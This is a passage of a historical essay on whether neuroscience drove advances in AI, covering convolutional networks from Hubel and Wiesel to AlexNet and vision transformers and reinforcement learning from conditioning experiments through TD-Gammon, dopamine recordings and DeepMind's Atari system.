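Hubel and Wiesel suggested a wiring scheme to explain the difference. A complex cell might receive signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. Any one of them could excite it, so it would respond to an edge at any of those positions. They also suggested that a cell that combined signals from several complex cells could recognise a shape in many positions, so the brain would not need thousands of separate cells for each shape. They called the scheme tentative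 and warned readers not to take it literally.

### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a computer program. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network that alternates two kinds of layer. "S-cells" detect features, as simple cells do, and "C-cells" tolerate shifts in position, as complex cells do. Fukushima knew that physiologists had found connections that reach complex cells without passing through simple ones, but he thought the original hierarchy captured the main flow of information.

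He arranged the S-cells in sheets. All the cells in one sheet respond to the same feature, each at a different position. A C-cell takes its input from a small patch of one sheet and responds strongly if at least one S-cell in the patch does. When the network is shown a capital A, for example, cells in the first S-layer respond to the peak and the two points where the crossbar meets the legs. Cells in the next S-layer respond when those features are in roughly the right arrangement. After three rounds of S-cells and C-cells, a single cell responds to an A anywhere in the image.

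The output of an S-cell is, in simplified form,

output = r × max(0, (1 + e) / (1 + h) − 1)

where e is the weighted total of the excitatory inputs, h is the weighted inhibition, and r controls how selective the cell is. The cell is silent unless excitation exceeds inhibition.

The network learned without labeled examples. Each time a pattern appeared, the most active S-cell in a small area strengthened its connections from the active inputs, much as Hebb had proposed. Every other cell in the same sheet then received the same change, so all the cells in the sheet continued to detect the same feature.

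Fukushima showed the program the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, on a grid of 16 by 16 points. It then recognised examples he had shifted, distorted or partly erased. It could also tell the letters X, Y, T and Z apart. It worked with all ten digits only if he tuned the settings and presented the examples skilfully. His computer lacked the memory for a larger version. He expected the method to improve character-reading machines greatly, but he reported no error rate and no comparison with the readers businesses already used, so there is no measured gain in capability from 1980.

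### Backpropagation and shared weights

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They noted its resemblance to the neocognitron, but justified the design with the geometric argument that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts too.

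Convolution puts this into practice. A filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every pixel under the filter by the weight above it and adds up the products. For example, moving the filter (−1, 1) along the pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The 1 marks where dark changes to light. If that edge moves one pixel, the 1 moves with it. The grid of sums is called a feature map.

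Weight sharing, which uses one set of weights for a whole map, greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. The first layer of the 1989 network had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, or 2,304 units in all, and the input was a grid of 28 by 28 points. The network also had to learn a constant for each unit.

| Connections of the first layer | Calculation | Values to learn |
|---|---|---|
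| Every unit connects to the whole image | 2,304 × (784 + 1) | 1,808,640 |
| Every unit connects to a 5-by-5 patch, with its own weights | 2,304 × (25 + 1) | 59,904 |
| All units in a map share one set of weights | 4 × (25 + 1) | 104 |

The complete network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate values to learn, because many connections shared the same weight. Three-quarters of those values were in the final layer, where no weights were shared. Le Cun and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 training images, and a network with millions of free weights could have memorised that many without learning anything that applied to new images.

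After three days of training on a workstation, the network misread 3.4 per cent of 2,707 new digits, most of them from handwritten zip codes on US mail. To reach an error rate of 1 per cent, it had to reject 5.7 per cent of the digits as too uncertain. The team thought the network performed about as well as any existing method.

Convolutional networks remained among the best methods for recognising digits, but their lead was small. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, compared many techniques on a standard set of digits. The best convolutional system misread 0.7 per cent, and the best support vector machine, a method with no connection to the brain, misread 0.8 per cent. Banks were already using convolutional networks to read cheques by then, 14 years before AlexNet.

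### Where the design contradicts the recordings

Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, but points out that the networks contradicted the data from the start. Every unit in a feature map is a shifted copy of the others, but Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells had receptive fields of many shapes, with widths from about 4 to 10 degrees. In 1974 the pair also reported that fields grow larger with distance from the centre of vision, in a study that Fukushima did not cite. Fukushima and his successors left out other properties that the pair had reported, such as the cells' preferences for one eye or for movement in one direction.

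Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A convolutional layer contains many filters, so neighbouring cells with differently shaped receptive fields could belong to different feature maps. The design requires only that each kind of cell recur at every position, and 45 cells are too few to rule that out. The 1974 result is stronger evidence, because a filter of fixed size cannot represent receptive fields that grow towards the edge of vision.

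Weight sharing also needs a way to keep thousands of separate synapses identical. Fukushima admitted in 1980 that nobody knew whether real synapses change in this way. He pointed to fish and amphibians, in which nerve fibres from the eye can grow back after injury. If a surgeon removes half of the optic tectum, the part of the brain where these fibres end, the whole retina forms an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* quotes him as saying that this regrowth inspired his method for keeping connections shared. The inspiration was loose, because the experiments showed that regrowing fibres keep their order, not that cells across the visual field have the same weights.

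Gershman argues that weight sharing, though biologically doubtful, had great practical value because it sharply cut the number of weights. His view is supported by a 2012 network from Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford. Each unit took input from a small patch of the image but kept its own weights, a design they described as more biologically plausible. The network had a billion connections and trained for three days on 1,000 machines. On a collection of about 10,000 image categories, it chose the right label 19.2 per cent of the time. AlexNet, which shared its weights and trained on two graphics chips, scored 32.6 per cent on the same collection. The systems differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to weight sharing alone, but one would expect a very different result if closeness to the cortex were the main source of performance.

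Researchers who followed the physiology more closely did not produce the breakthrough either. In 2007 Thomas Serre, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues described a model of the visual cortex that also alternated layers of simple and complex cells. It competed well with other programs on small collections of images, but no model of this kind later led the large contests.

Fukushima took the neocognitron's alternation of feature detection and pooling (combining neighbouring responses to tolerate shifts) from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed the mechanism, and he named them as his source. The neocognitron is the clearest case up to 1990 of a brain finding that supplied the structure of a working program, although engineers might have found that structure anyway, since scanning an image with small filters was routine in image processing by the 1970s.

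### AlexNet's result

Testing these networks on ordinary photographs required far more labelled images than researchers had. Fei-Fei Li's group introduced ImageNet in 2009 and hired people online to label its photographs, which eventually numbered more than 15 million in about 22,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset of ImageNet with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The top-1 error counts only the best guess.

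Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described their 2012 entry, which others later named AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. It had 60 million weights, more than 20,000 times as many as the 1989 network, and took five to six days to train on two graphics chips made for video games.

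The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were trained on additional images, and had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent. The next-best team reached 26.2 per cent by combining classifiers built on hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Without the additional images, an average of five networks had an error of 16.4 per cent, and a single network 18.2 per cent.

### Dividing the credit

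Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of many of their choices. This table shows each effect as a rise in top-5 error unless otherwise noted.

| What the team removed or reduced | Cost |
|---|---|
| One of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 points of top-1 error |
| Half the filters in each convolutional layer, leaving one chip | 1.2 points |
| Normalisation modelled on real neurons | 1.2 points |
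| Overlap between neighbouring pooling areas | 0.3 points |
| Random changes to colour and brightness in training | More than 1 point of top-1 error |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.3 points |
| Averaging over five networks | 1.8 points |
| Rectified units | Training about six times slower in a smaller network |
| Dropout | "Substantial overfitting", with no figure |

These losses cannot be added up, because each depends on what else is in the network. The team also could not run the most informative experiment, removing convolution altogether. By their unit counts, a first layer without it would have needed about 38 billion weights, or roughly 150 gigabytes of memory at four bytes each, and each of their chips had three gigabytes. Even with small patches, separate weights for every unit would have meant 92 million weights in the first layer, compared with about 35,000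 when the units shared them. Convolution therefore made AlexNet possible. Limiting each unit to a small patch, like the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel recorded, cut the first layer's weights by a factor of about 400. Weight sharing, which their recordings did not suggest, cut them by a further factor of about 2,600.

Pooling also came from the cat research, but later work showed it could be replaced. In 2014 Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues swapped pooling layers for convolutions that skip positions and lost no accuracy on several image tests.

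**Rectified units** output their total input, x, when it is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, x). Most earlier networks used S-shaped curves, which flatten at both ends, and backpropagation passes back almost no error signal where the curve is flat. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 whenever it is active, so learning stays fast. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked rectified units as the most important of their network's unusual features, and said they could not have experimented with such large networks using S-shaped curves.

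People disagree about whether the rectified unit came from biology. Alston Householder used a similar function in 1941 to model nerve fibres. Fukushima's S-cells also use it, written as max(0, …) in his formula, and he likened their outputs to firing rates, which cannot fall below zero. In 2011 Xavier Glorot and colleagues argued for rectified units partly on the grounds that real neurons are silent most of the time. But Krizhevsky's team took the idea from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, who had derived it as a shortcut for adding up many on-off units in a Boltzmann machine, and the team said they used it for speed. Biologists had the function first, but engineers returned to it because of its slope, so this is closer to two fields arriving at the same function separately than to one deriving it from the other.

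**Normalisation** was the one component that the team explicitly traced to real neurons. Some active neurons suppress their neighbours, an effect called lateral inhibition. AlexNet imitated it by dividing each unit's activity by a quantity that grows with the activity of up to five filters at the same position, including its own:

new activity = activity / (2 + 0.0001 × sum of squared activities)^0.75

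After this step, a unit with an activity of 100 ends up at about 44 if its neighbours are silent, and at about 23 if its four neighbours are also at 100. Removing the step lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, about a seventh of AlexNet's 8.7-point lead over the best earlier result on the 2010 test images. But in 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that it gave no improvement in a deeper network. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, leaves it out as a historical artefact replaced by batch normalisation, a purely statistical method.

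**Dropout** switches off each unit in two of the final layers with a probability of one half for each training image. Units can't depend on particular other units, so each has to learn features that are useful in many combinations. At test time, all the units are active and the network halves their outputs. Hassabis's 2017 review traces dropout to the randomness with which real neurons fire. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead presented it as a way to average many networks with little extra computation, and in 2014 Hinton's group cited the role of sexual reproduction in evolution as a motivation. Gershman treats randomness in the brain as an example of convergence, because the theories about its purpose mostly come from engineering.

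Neither the graphics chips nor the data came from neuroscience. Before such chips, convolutional networks required too much computation to use on large photographs, and earlier labelled collections held only tens of thousands of images. Even with 1.2 million images, AlexNet overfitted (memorised its training examples) unless the team also trained it on random crops and mirror images. Krizhevsky and colleagues said they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger collections.

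Hubel and Wiesel's best-known discovery was that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters also respond to such edges, but nobody designed them to. The filters began as random numbers and became edge detectors through training. This is good evidence that the cortex and the network solve the same problem in a similar way. It also shows that engineers with enough data did not need the cat recordings to learn that edge detectors are useful.

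### Three to six years ahead of trend

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet's 16.4 per cent error rate with the best results of the two previous years, 28.2 per cent in 2010 and about 25.8 per cent in 2011. It calculates the size of the jump in years by dividing the progress made in 2012 by the progress made the year before, then subtracting the one year that passed.

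| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years' worth | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts rounds these to three, four and six years. It considers the second and third scales more plausible, because reducing an error rate from 50 to 49 per cent should be easier than reducing it from 2 to 1 per cent. None of the jumps reaches ten years. Using the winning entry's error rate of 15.3 per cent instead gives about three, five and seven years.

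The contest's new test images each year don't explain the result, because Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran a single network on the 2010 images and it beat the earlier results. Its error was 17.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 and 25.7 per cent for the best earlier ones. That put it between 2.5 and 5 years ahead, depending on the scale used.

The larger weakness is that the trend rests on only two points. If the best team of 2011 had scored 27.2 per cent instead of 25.8, the same calculation would give jumps of about 10, 13 and 18 years. If it had scored 24.4, the first two jumps would be only one and two years. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The figures give a rough size for the jump, but they can't show whether it would pass a ten-year threshold if a longer record existed.

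The lowest error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 9 per cent of its previous value in 2011 and by 36 per cent in 2012. It then dropped to 11.7 per cent in 2013, 6.7 in 2014 and 3.6 in 2015, an average fall of about 40 per cent a year after AlexNet. As in many of the historical cases that Grace reviewed, the jump coincided with a lasting increase in the pace of progress, which mattered more than AlexNet's lead in 2012.

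### Other tests of vision and speech

The jump was smaller on a larger collection of about 10,000 categories. Jia Deng and colleagues' system chose the right label 6.4 per cent of the time in 2010, and Jorge Sánchez and Florent Perronnin's reached 16.7 per cent in 2011. AlexNet reached 32.6 per cent in 2012, only about half a year ahead of the trend from those two results. This trend also has just two earlier points, and the first may have been low because few people had tried the task.

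Object detection, the task of naming and locating each object in a photograph, is a better place to look for a large break. In late 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues adapted AlexNet to this task and scored 53.3 per cent on a standard test, at least 12 points above the previous best. They said earlier progress had levelled off. The result was more than ten years ahead of the trend if scores had been rising by one point a year, but only about three years ahead if they had been rising by three. The flatter the earlier trend, the more this estimate depends on small differences between past results.

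Neural networks made a similar advance in speech recognition slightly earlier. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues used one to cut the share of words wrongly transcribed in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, with the same 309 hours of training speech. An older kind of system had already reached 18.6 per cent, but it was trained on about 2,000 hours. The network therefore needed much less training speech to match the best existing accuracy. It wasn't convolutional, so its gain didn't come from research on the visual cortex.

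There was also some warning before the 2012 contest. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues entered convolutional networks, trained on graphics chips, in a contest to read German traffic signs. Their final system misread 0.54 per cent of the signs, while people misread 1.16 per cent. That result gave researchers reason to expect that the same method would do well on larger photographs.

### The lag at each step

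| Step | Lag |
|---|---|
| Complex cells (1962) to the neocognitron (1980) | 18 years |
| Neocognitron to a similar network trained with backpropagation (1989) | 9 years |
| That network to AlexNet (2012) | 23 years |

AlexNet came 53 years after the first recordings and 50 years after the description of complex cells. Of those 50 years, it took 18 to turn the finding into a program and another 32 for the program's descendants to make a large gain in classifying photographs. The descendants were used to read cheques earlier, but there they had only a narrow lead over other methods.

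No new discovery about the brain triggered the final step to AlexNet, which had been delayed mainly by a lack of computing power and labelled images. A forecaster had decades to learn about the method, but much less time to see that it was about to succeed. ImageNet appeared only three years before AlexNet, and Hinton's group first described dropout in 2012, the same year as AlexNet.

### Vision transformers and convolution today

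In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that a network could classify images very well without a stack of convolutional layers. Their vision transformer adapts the design behind large language models. It cuts an image into squares, for example of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A process called attention then updates each list using information from the others, however far apart the squares are.

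The large vision transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on the 1.3 million ImageNet contest images. After training on about 300 million images, the best one reached 88.6 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. A large convolutional network trained on the same images reached 87.5 per cent and used about four times as much computing. Convolutional networks' built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together helps most when examples are scarce, because a network with enough examples can learn such patterns itself.

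The vision transformer dropped the small receptive fields and the alternation of simple and complex layers, which were the parts of the design that came most directly from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings in cats. It still applies the same weights to every square of the image, although this weight sharing was the feature with the weakest support in those recordings.

Convolution remained competitive after 2020. In 2021 Ze Liu and colleagues improved vision transformers by restricting attention to local windows and merging neighbouring squares at later stages, which restored much of the old hierarchy. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues updated a convolutional network with training methods and design details from transformers, and it matched the transformers of the time. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached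 90.4 per cent on ImageNet, comparable to vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.

By 2025 transformers had become the usual choice for the largest vision systems. Meta's DINOv3, released that August, is a vision transformer with seven billion weights, but Meta also used it to train smaller convolutional networks for devices with little computing power. Google chose an encoder from its mostly convolutional MobileNet family for Gemma 3n, a 2025 model that runs on phones. Ultralytics' YOLO26, a real-time object detector released in January 2026, still relies mainly on convolution.

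## From animal learning to reinforcement learning, 1972 to 2020

Convolutional networks learned to read digits and classify photographs from examples labelled with the right answer. A reinforcement learning program instead acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and has to work out which of its actions led to it. Zador and colleagues say that insights into both animal behaviour and neural activity inspired reinforcement learning. The dates fit inspiration from animal behaviour much better, because psychologists had studied reward for decades before the main algorithms appeared, while the recordings of neurons that match those algorithms came years afterwards.

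### Conditioning experiments and Klopf's neurons

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the classic case of Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which learned to associate a signal such as a ringing bell with food that arrived shortly afterwards. Pavlov also found that once a bell predicts food, a light that regularly comes before the bell can make the dog salivate too, even if food has never followed the light directly. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. It suggests that a signal that predicts a reward can act as a reward itself.

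Edward Thorndike studied actions instead of signals. He watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation where satisfaction has followed that action before. He called this the "law of effect".

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put much of what psychologists knew about conditioning into one formula:

change in association = learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

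The formula explains why an animal that already expects food after a tone learns almost nothing about a light that the experimenter then adds. The food does not surprise the animal, so the term in brackets is close to zero. The formula is essentially Widrow and Hoff's rule of 1960, and engineers and psychologists reached the same mechanism separately.

Also in 1972, Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, proposed that every neuron seeks excitation as a reward and avoids inhibition as a punishment. In his account, if a neuron fires and more excitation follows, it strengthens the synapses that made it fire. Klopf had no recordings that showed neurons learning this way.

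The Air Force paid the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether Klopf's theory had merit. Andrew Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) that he joined the project in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher. Richard Sutton, a graduate student with a degree in psychology, arrived soon afterwards. They had almost complete freedom and only had to deliver reports. They rejected parts of the theory but kept the idea that a learner should try to maximise reward.

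This differed from what most machine learning researchers were doing, although many of them thought they were doing the same thing. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes an error, which measures how far an answer was from the correct one, from an evaluation, which only measures how good the result was. A film critic can give a film two stars without knowing how to make a better one. Both the perceptron and Widrow and Hoff's device learned from errors, even though Widrow and Hoff described their method as trial and error. In 1954, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley had simulated a network that learned from rewards, but within a year they had moved on to classifying patterns.

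### The temporal-difference update

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess player may lose on move 60 because of a mistake on move 20. Sutton's 1984 dissertation dealt with this problem, and in 1988 he published the solution in a general form, which he called temporal-difference (TD) learning. Its simplest version is

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α × [Rₜ₊₁ + γ × V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

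Sₜ is the state, or situation, at time t, and Sₜ₊₁ is the state one step later. V(S) is the learner's estimate of the total reward it will collect from state S onwards. Rₜ₊₁ is the reward received during the step. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. The expression in square brackets is the TD error, the difference between two predictions made one step apart, after allowing for any reward received in between.

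Suppose a simulated rat values the entrance of a maze at 0.5 and a junction further in at 0.8. It walks from the entrance to the junction and finds no food on the way. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the entrance's new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. The rat has learned without eating because it reached a better place than it expected. The junction acted as a reward, just as Pavlov's bell did for the light.

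Learning from later predictions also makes better use of limited experience. A program might reach a rare board position only once. The next move leads to a familiar position from which the program wins three games in four, but it loses this time. A method that waits for the final result would count the rare position as a loss. TD learning instead moves the rare position's estimated value towards three-quarters, which is probably closer to the truth.

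In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used the idea to balance a pole on a moving cart. One part of their program, the actor, pushed the cart left or right, while the other, the critic, used a TD rule to predict failure. The only outside signal was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track, but changes in the critic's predictions gave the actor immediate feedback on its last push.

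### How much the animal data contributed

After he and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, Barto said in an interview that the algorithm is "based on animal learning theory, where predictors of reward act as reward themselves" (Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

Gershman thinks the influence was real but weak. He compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with a chapter they published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the TD algorithm, whose logic they had worked out a few years earlier. He argues that if the data had strongly inspired the algorithm, one would expect it to have appeared in 1981. In between, they slowly clarified the problem that a learning machine has to solve. The right model of animal learning became clear only after they had solved the engineering problem.

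The two publications are closer than this comparison implies. The 1981 model already adjusted each connection according to the change in a unit's output from one moment to the next, which is a large part of the TD update. But it combined the reward and the prediction of reward in a single output. The later algorithm separated them, so V became an estimate of a definite quantity, and Sutton could prove that the estimates converge under certain conditions. Sutton and Barto seem to have derived most of the rule from the conditioning experiments, and its final form came from mathematics.

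Better support for Gershman comes from people who arrived at similar rules by other routes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted the score of each position towards the score of a later one. Samuel seems to have started from Claude Shannon's suggestions for a chess program, and he did not mention animals. Barto says that he and Sutton did not fully appreciate the connection to Samuel's work at first. In 1977 Ian Witten published the simplest TD rule as part of a method for controlling machines.

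Another route was dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It finds the best decision at every stage of a problem by working backwards from the end, but normally requires knowing all the problem's rules. Chris Watkins, who invented an important method called Q-learning in 1989, recalls in *Turing Award 2025* asking what would happen if a small animal lived inside such a problem without knowing the rules. He realised that reinforcement learning could be dynamic programming done a little at a time, from experience.

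Second-order conditioning supplied an essential part of Sutton and Barto's algorithm, but Samuel's and Witten's work shows that engineers could have found that part without the experiments. Researchers discovered second-order conditioning by studying behaviour and didn't need to examine neurons. The project's one idea about neurons, Klopf's, was a guess.

### TD-Gammon

The first large gain came in backgammon. Tesauro's Neurogammon, which won at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, had learned from experts' moves. His TD-Gammon, introduced in 1992, used no expert games and learned by playing both sides. Its network estimated the chance of winning from a board position. For each roll of the dice, the program considered the 20 or so possible plays and chose the one that led to the position with the highest estimate. After every move, it used backpropagation to adjust the network's weights so that its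 previous estimate moved towards the new one.

At first it played almost at random, and a game could last thousands of moves. It improved quickly after a few dozen games.

| Version | Games of self-play | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0, given only the rules and the raw board | 300,000 | Other programs | About level with the best |
| 1.0, with hand-designed features added | 300,000 | World-class players | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
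| 2.0, also looking a move further ahead | 800,000 | Grandmasters | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1, with a larger network | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | Lost 1 point in 40 games |

In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro rated the version without expert features as a strong intermediate player and the latest version as extremely close to the world's best. Dice make results over 40 games noisy, but grandmasters who studied the program's moves also thought highly of them. Leading players changed how they played some openings as a result.

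TD-Gammon had a large lead over earlier programs. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) treats the comparison with Neurogammon as a test of TD learning against learning from expert examples, since Tesauro had built both programs around neural networks. Version 1.0 of TD-Gammon, which also had expert features, was clearly stronger than Neurogammon. As with Neurogammon, though, the lead can't be converted into years of progress.

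TD learning may also explain only part of TD-Gammon's success, because Tesauro introduced self-play at the same time. A network can also learn backgammon through self-play with a much cruder method. The method makes small random changes to a copy of the network, plays the copy against the original, and moves the original's weights slightly towards the copy's if the copy wins. A network trained this way won about 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong program that Tesauro had released as a yardstick. That is well short of TD-Gammon, but it suggests that backgammon suits learning by self-play, perhaps because the dice keep producing new positions.

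Barto was surprised by how little computation TD-Gammon needed. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and he estimated that the fastest computers of the time would have needed more than 1,000 years to go through them once using ordinary dynamic programming. TD-Gammon needed only about a million games because it learned only about the positions that came up in them.

The gain did not spread quickly to other tasks. Barto's student Robert Crites trained a program to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, and it outperformed the best methods he and Barto knew of. They never tried it in a real building, because Crites took an unrelated job after his doctorate. TD-Gammon came only four years after Sutton's general paper, but reinforcement learning took another two decades to produce a comparable surprise across many tasks.

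### The error signal in dopamine neurons

In the late 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded the activity of monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. The monkeys received drops of juice, in some experiments shortly after a signal such as a light. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the neurons' firing closely resembled the TD error.

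The match is easiest to see when the reward is 1 and future rewards are not discounted. Before learning, every prediction is 0. After learning, the light predicts a reward of 1, but no earlier signal predicts the light.

| Event | TD error | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before learning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fired a burst |
| Light appears, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fired a burst |
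| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Kept their usual rate |
| Light appears but no juice follows | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fired less, at the time the juice was due |

The neurons' burst of firing moved from the juice to the earliest reliable sign that it was coming, and their firing dipped when the expected juice did not arrive. Neurons that simply signalled reward would have responded to the juice every time.

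Sutton calls this "the greatest interaction between engineering and natural science about the brain ever". But the ideas went from engineering to neuroscience. The 1997 paper appeared nine years after Sutton's general account of TD learning and five years after TD-Gammon. According to Barto, the theory developed with no knowledge of how dopamine neurons behave. This is an unusually close case of convergence, because a formula written for machines correctly described both the bursts and the dips in dopamine neurons' firing.

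Neuroscientists still argue about how closely dopamine signals match TD learning. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported dopamine signals in mice that they thought better fitted a different kind of learning, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause. Programs that use TD learning would work just as well if Jeong's account proved correct, because their designers did not rely on the dopamine results.

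### Experience replay in machines and rats

A program that learns from each step once and then forgets it wastes most of its experience. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, described a remedy called experience replay. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step, then learns from the stored steps repeatedly, as if they were happening again. Lin tested the method on a simulated creature that had to find food and avoid enemies. He justified it on practical grounds, arguing that real experience can be hard to collect and that some important events, such as collisions, are rare.

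Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported something similar in rats. They recorded from many cells at once in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. Many cells there are "place cells", which fire when the animal is in a particular location. Pairs of cells that had fired together while a rat explored were more likely to fire together in the sleep afterwards than in the sleep before. The rat's brain seemed to be reactivating its recent experience.

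Lin's version therefore came before the best-known recordings, but neuroscientists already had related ideas. In 1971 David Marr proposed that the hippocampus stores the day's events and passes them to the cortex during sleep. In 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson found that individual place cells active during waking fired more in later sleep. Lin could have drawn on either, but the reasons he gave came from engineering.

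Lin also noticed that replaying a sequence backwards works better, because information about a reward at the end then reaches the earlier steps in a single pass. In 2006, 14 years after Lin's work, David Foster and Wilson found that rats that had just run along a track reactivated their place cells in reverse order.

Hassabis nevertheless describes experience replay as directly inspired by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. Those theories may have inspired his company, DeepMind, to use it. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, and DeepMind called replay biologically inspired in its 2015 paper on Atari games. But when DeepMind first described the same system in 2013, it cited Lin and explained that random replay smooths out the training data. Neuroscience may have made DeepMind more confident in the method, but the working algorithm was already more than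 20 years old.

### The Atari system

The system in those two papers was the deep Q-network, or DQN. It learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, from the picture on the screen and the score. Convolutional layers processed the picture, and Q-learning trained the whole network. Q-learning estimates a value for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

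Here s is the state, a is the action and r is the reward. The rule is the TD update with one change, the assumption that the program will choose the best available action next.

Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks were often unstable. One reason is that successive screens look almost the same, so the network trains on thousands of similar examples in a row and loses what it learned elsewhere. Another is that every change to the weights also changes the target values the network is trained to match. To address the first problem, DQN used replay, storing its latest million steps and training on random batches of 32. It trained on one batch for every four actions, so it used each step about eight times on average. To address the second, it calculated the targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it replaced only occasionally.

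Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested DQN on 49 games in 2015. They trained a separate network for each game but used the same design and settings for all of them. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the games. On 29 it reached at least 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It scored 13 times as much as the tester on Breakout, in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball, but nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of steps before receiving any points. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days of play, while the tester practised each one for about two hours.

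The team also removed replay and the frozen copy in shorter training runs on five games. The table gives the best average score in each condition.

| Game | Full system | No frozen copy | No replay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

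Without replay, the scores fell by a factor of 2.6 to 31. Replay mattered more than the frozen copy in every game except Seaquest. The deep network was just as necessary, since the Breakout score fell to 3 when the team kept both techniques but replaced the network with a simple weighted sum of its inputs. Replay is the part of DQN for which DeepMind explicitly claimed a biological origin, but Lin had already devised it for practical reasons, so the ablation can't show that the gain came from neuroscience.

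The jump is hard to measure in years because the earlier record is so short. Researchers began using a common set of Atari games only in about 2012. On Breakout, two earlier learning methods had scored 5.2 and 6.1. The first version of DQN, in 2013, scored 168. If the difference between the earlier methods represented a year of progress, DQN's gain would equal 180 years of progress on a linear scale and 21 on a logarithmic one. Neither figure means much, because random play scores 1.7 and the earlier methods had barely improved on it. AI Impacts describes a similar problem with measures that start from zero.

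In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues reported that a program averaged 406 on Breakout by trying out future moves on a copy of the game. That was well above the first DQN and about equal to the 2015 version, which scored 401, but the program was far too slow to play in real time. Machines could therefore already play some of these games very well. DQN's advance was to learn to do so from the screen, at normal speed and without a copy of the game to experiment with.

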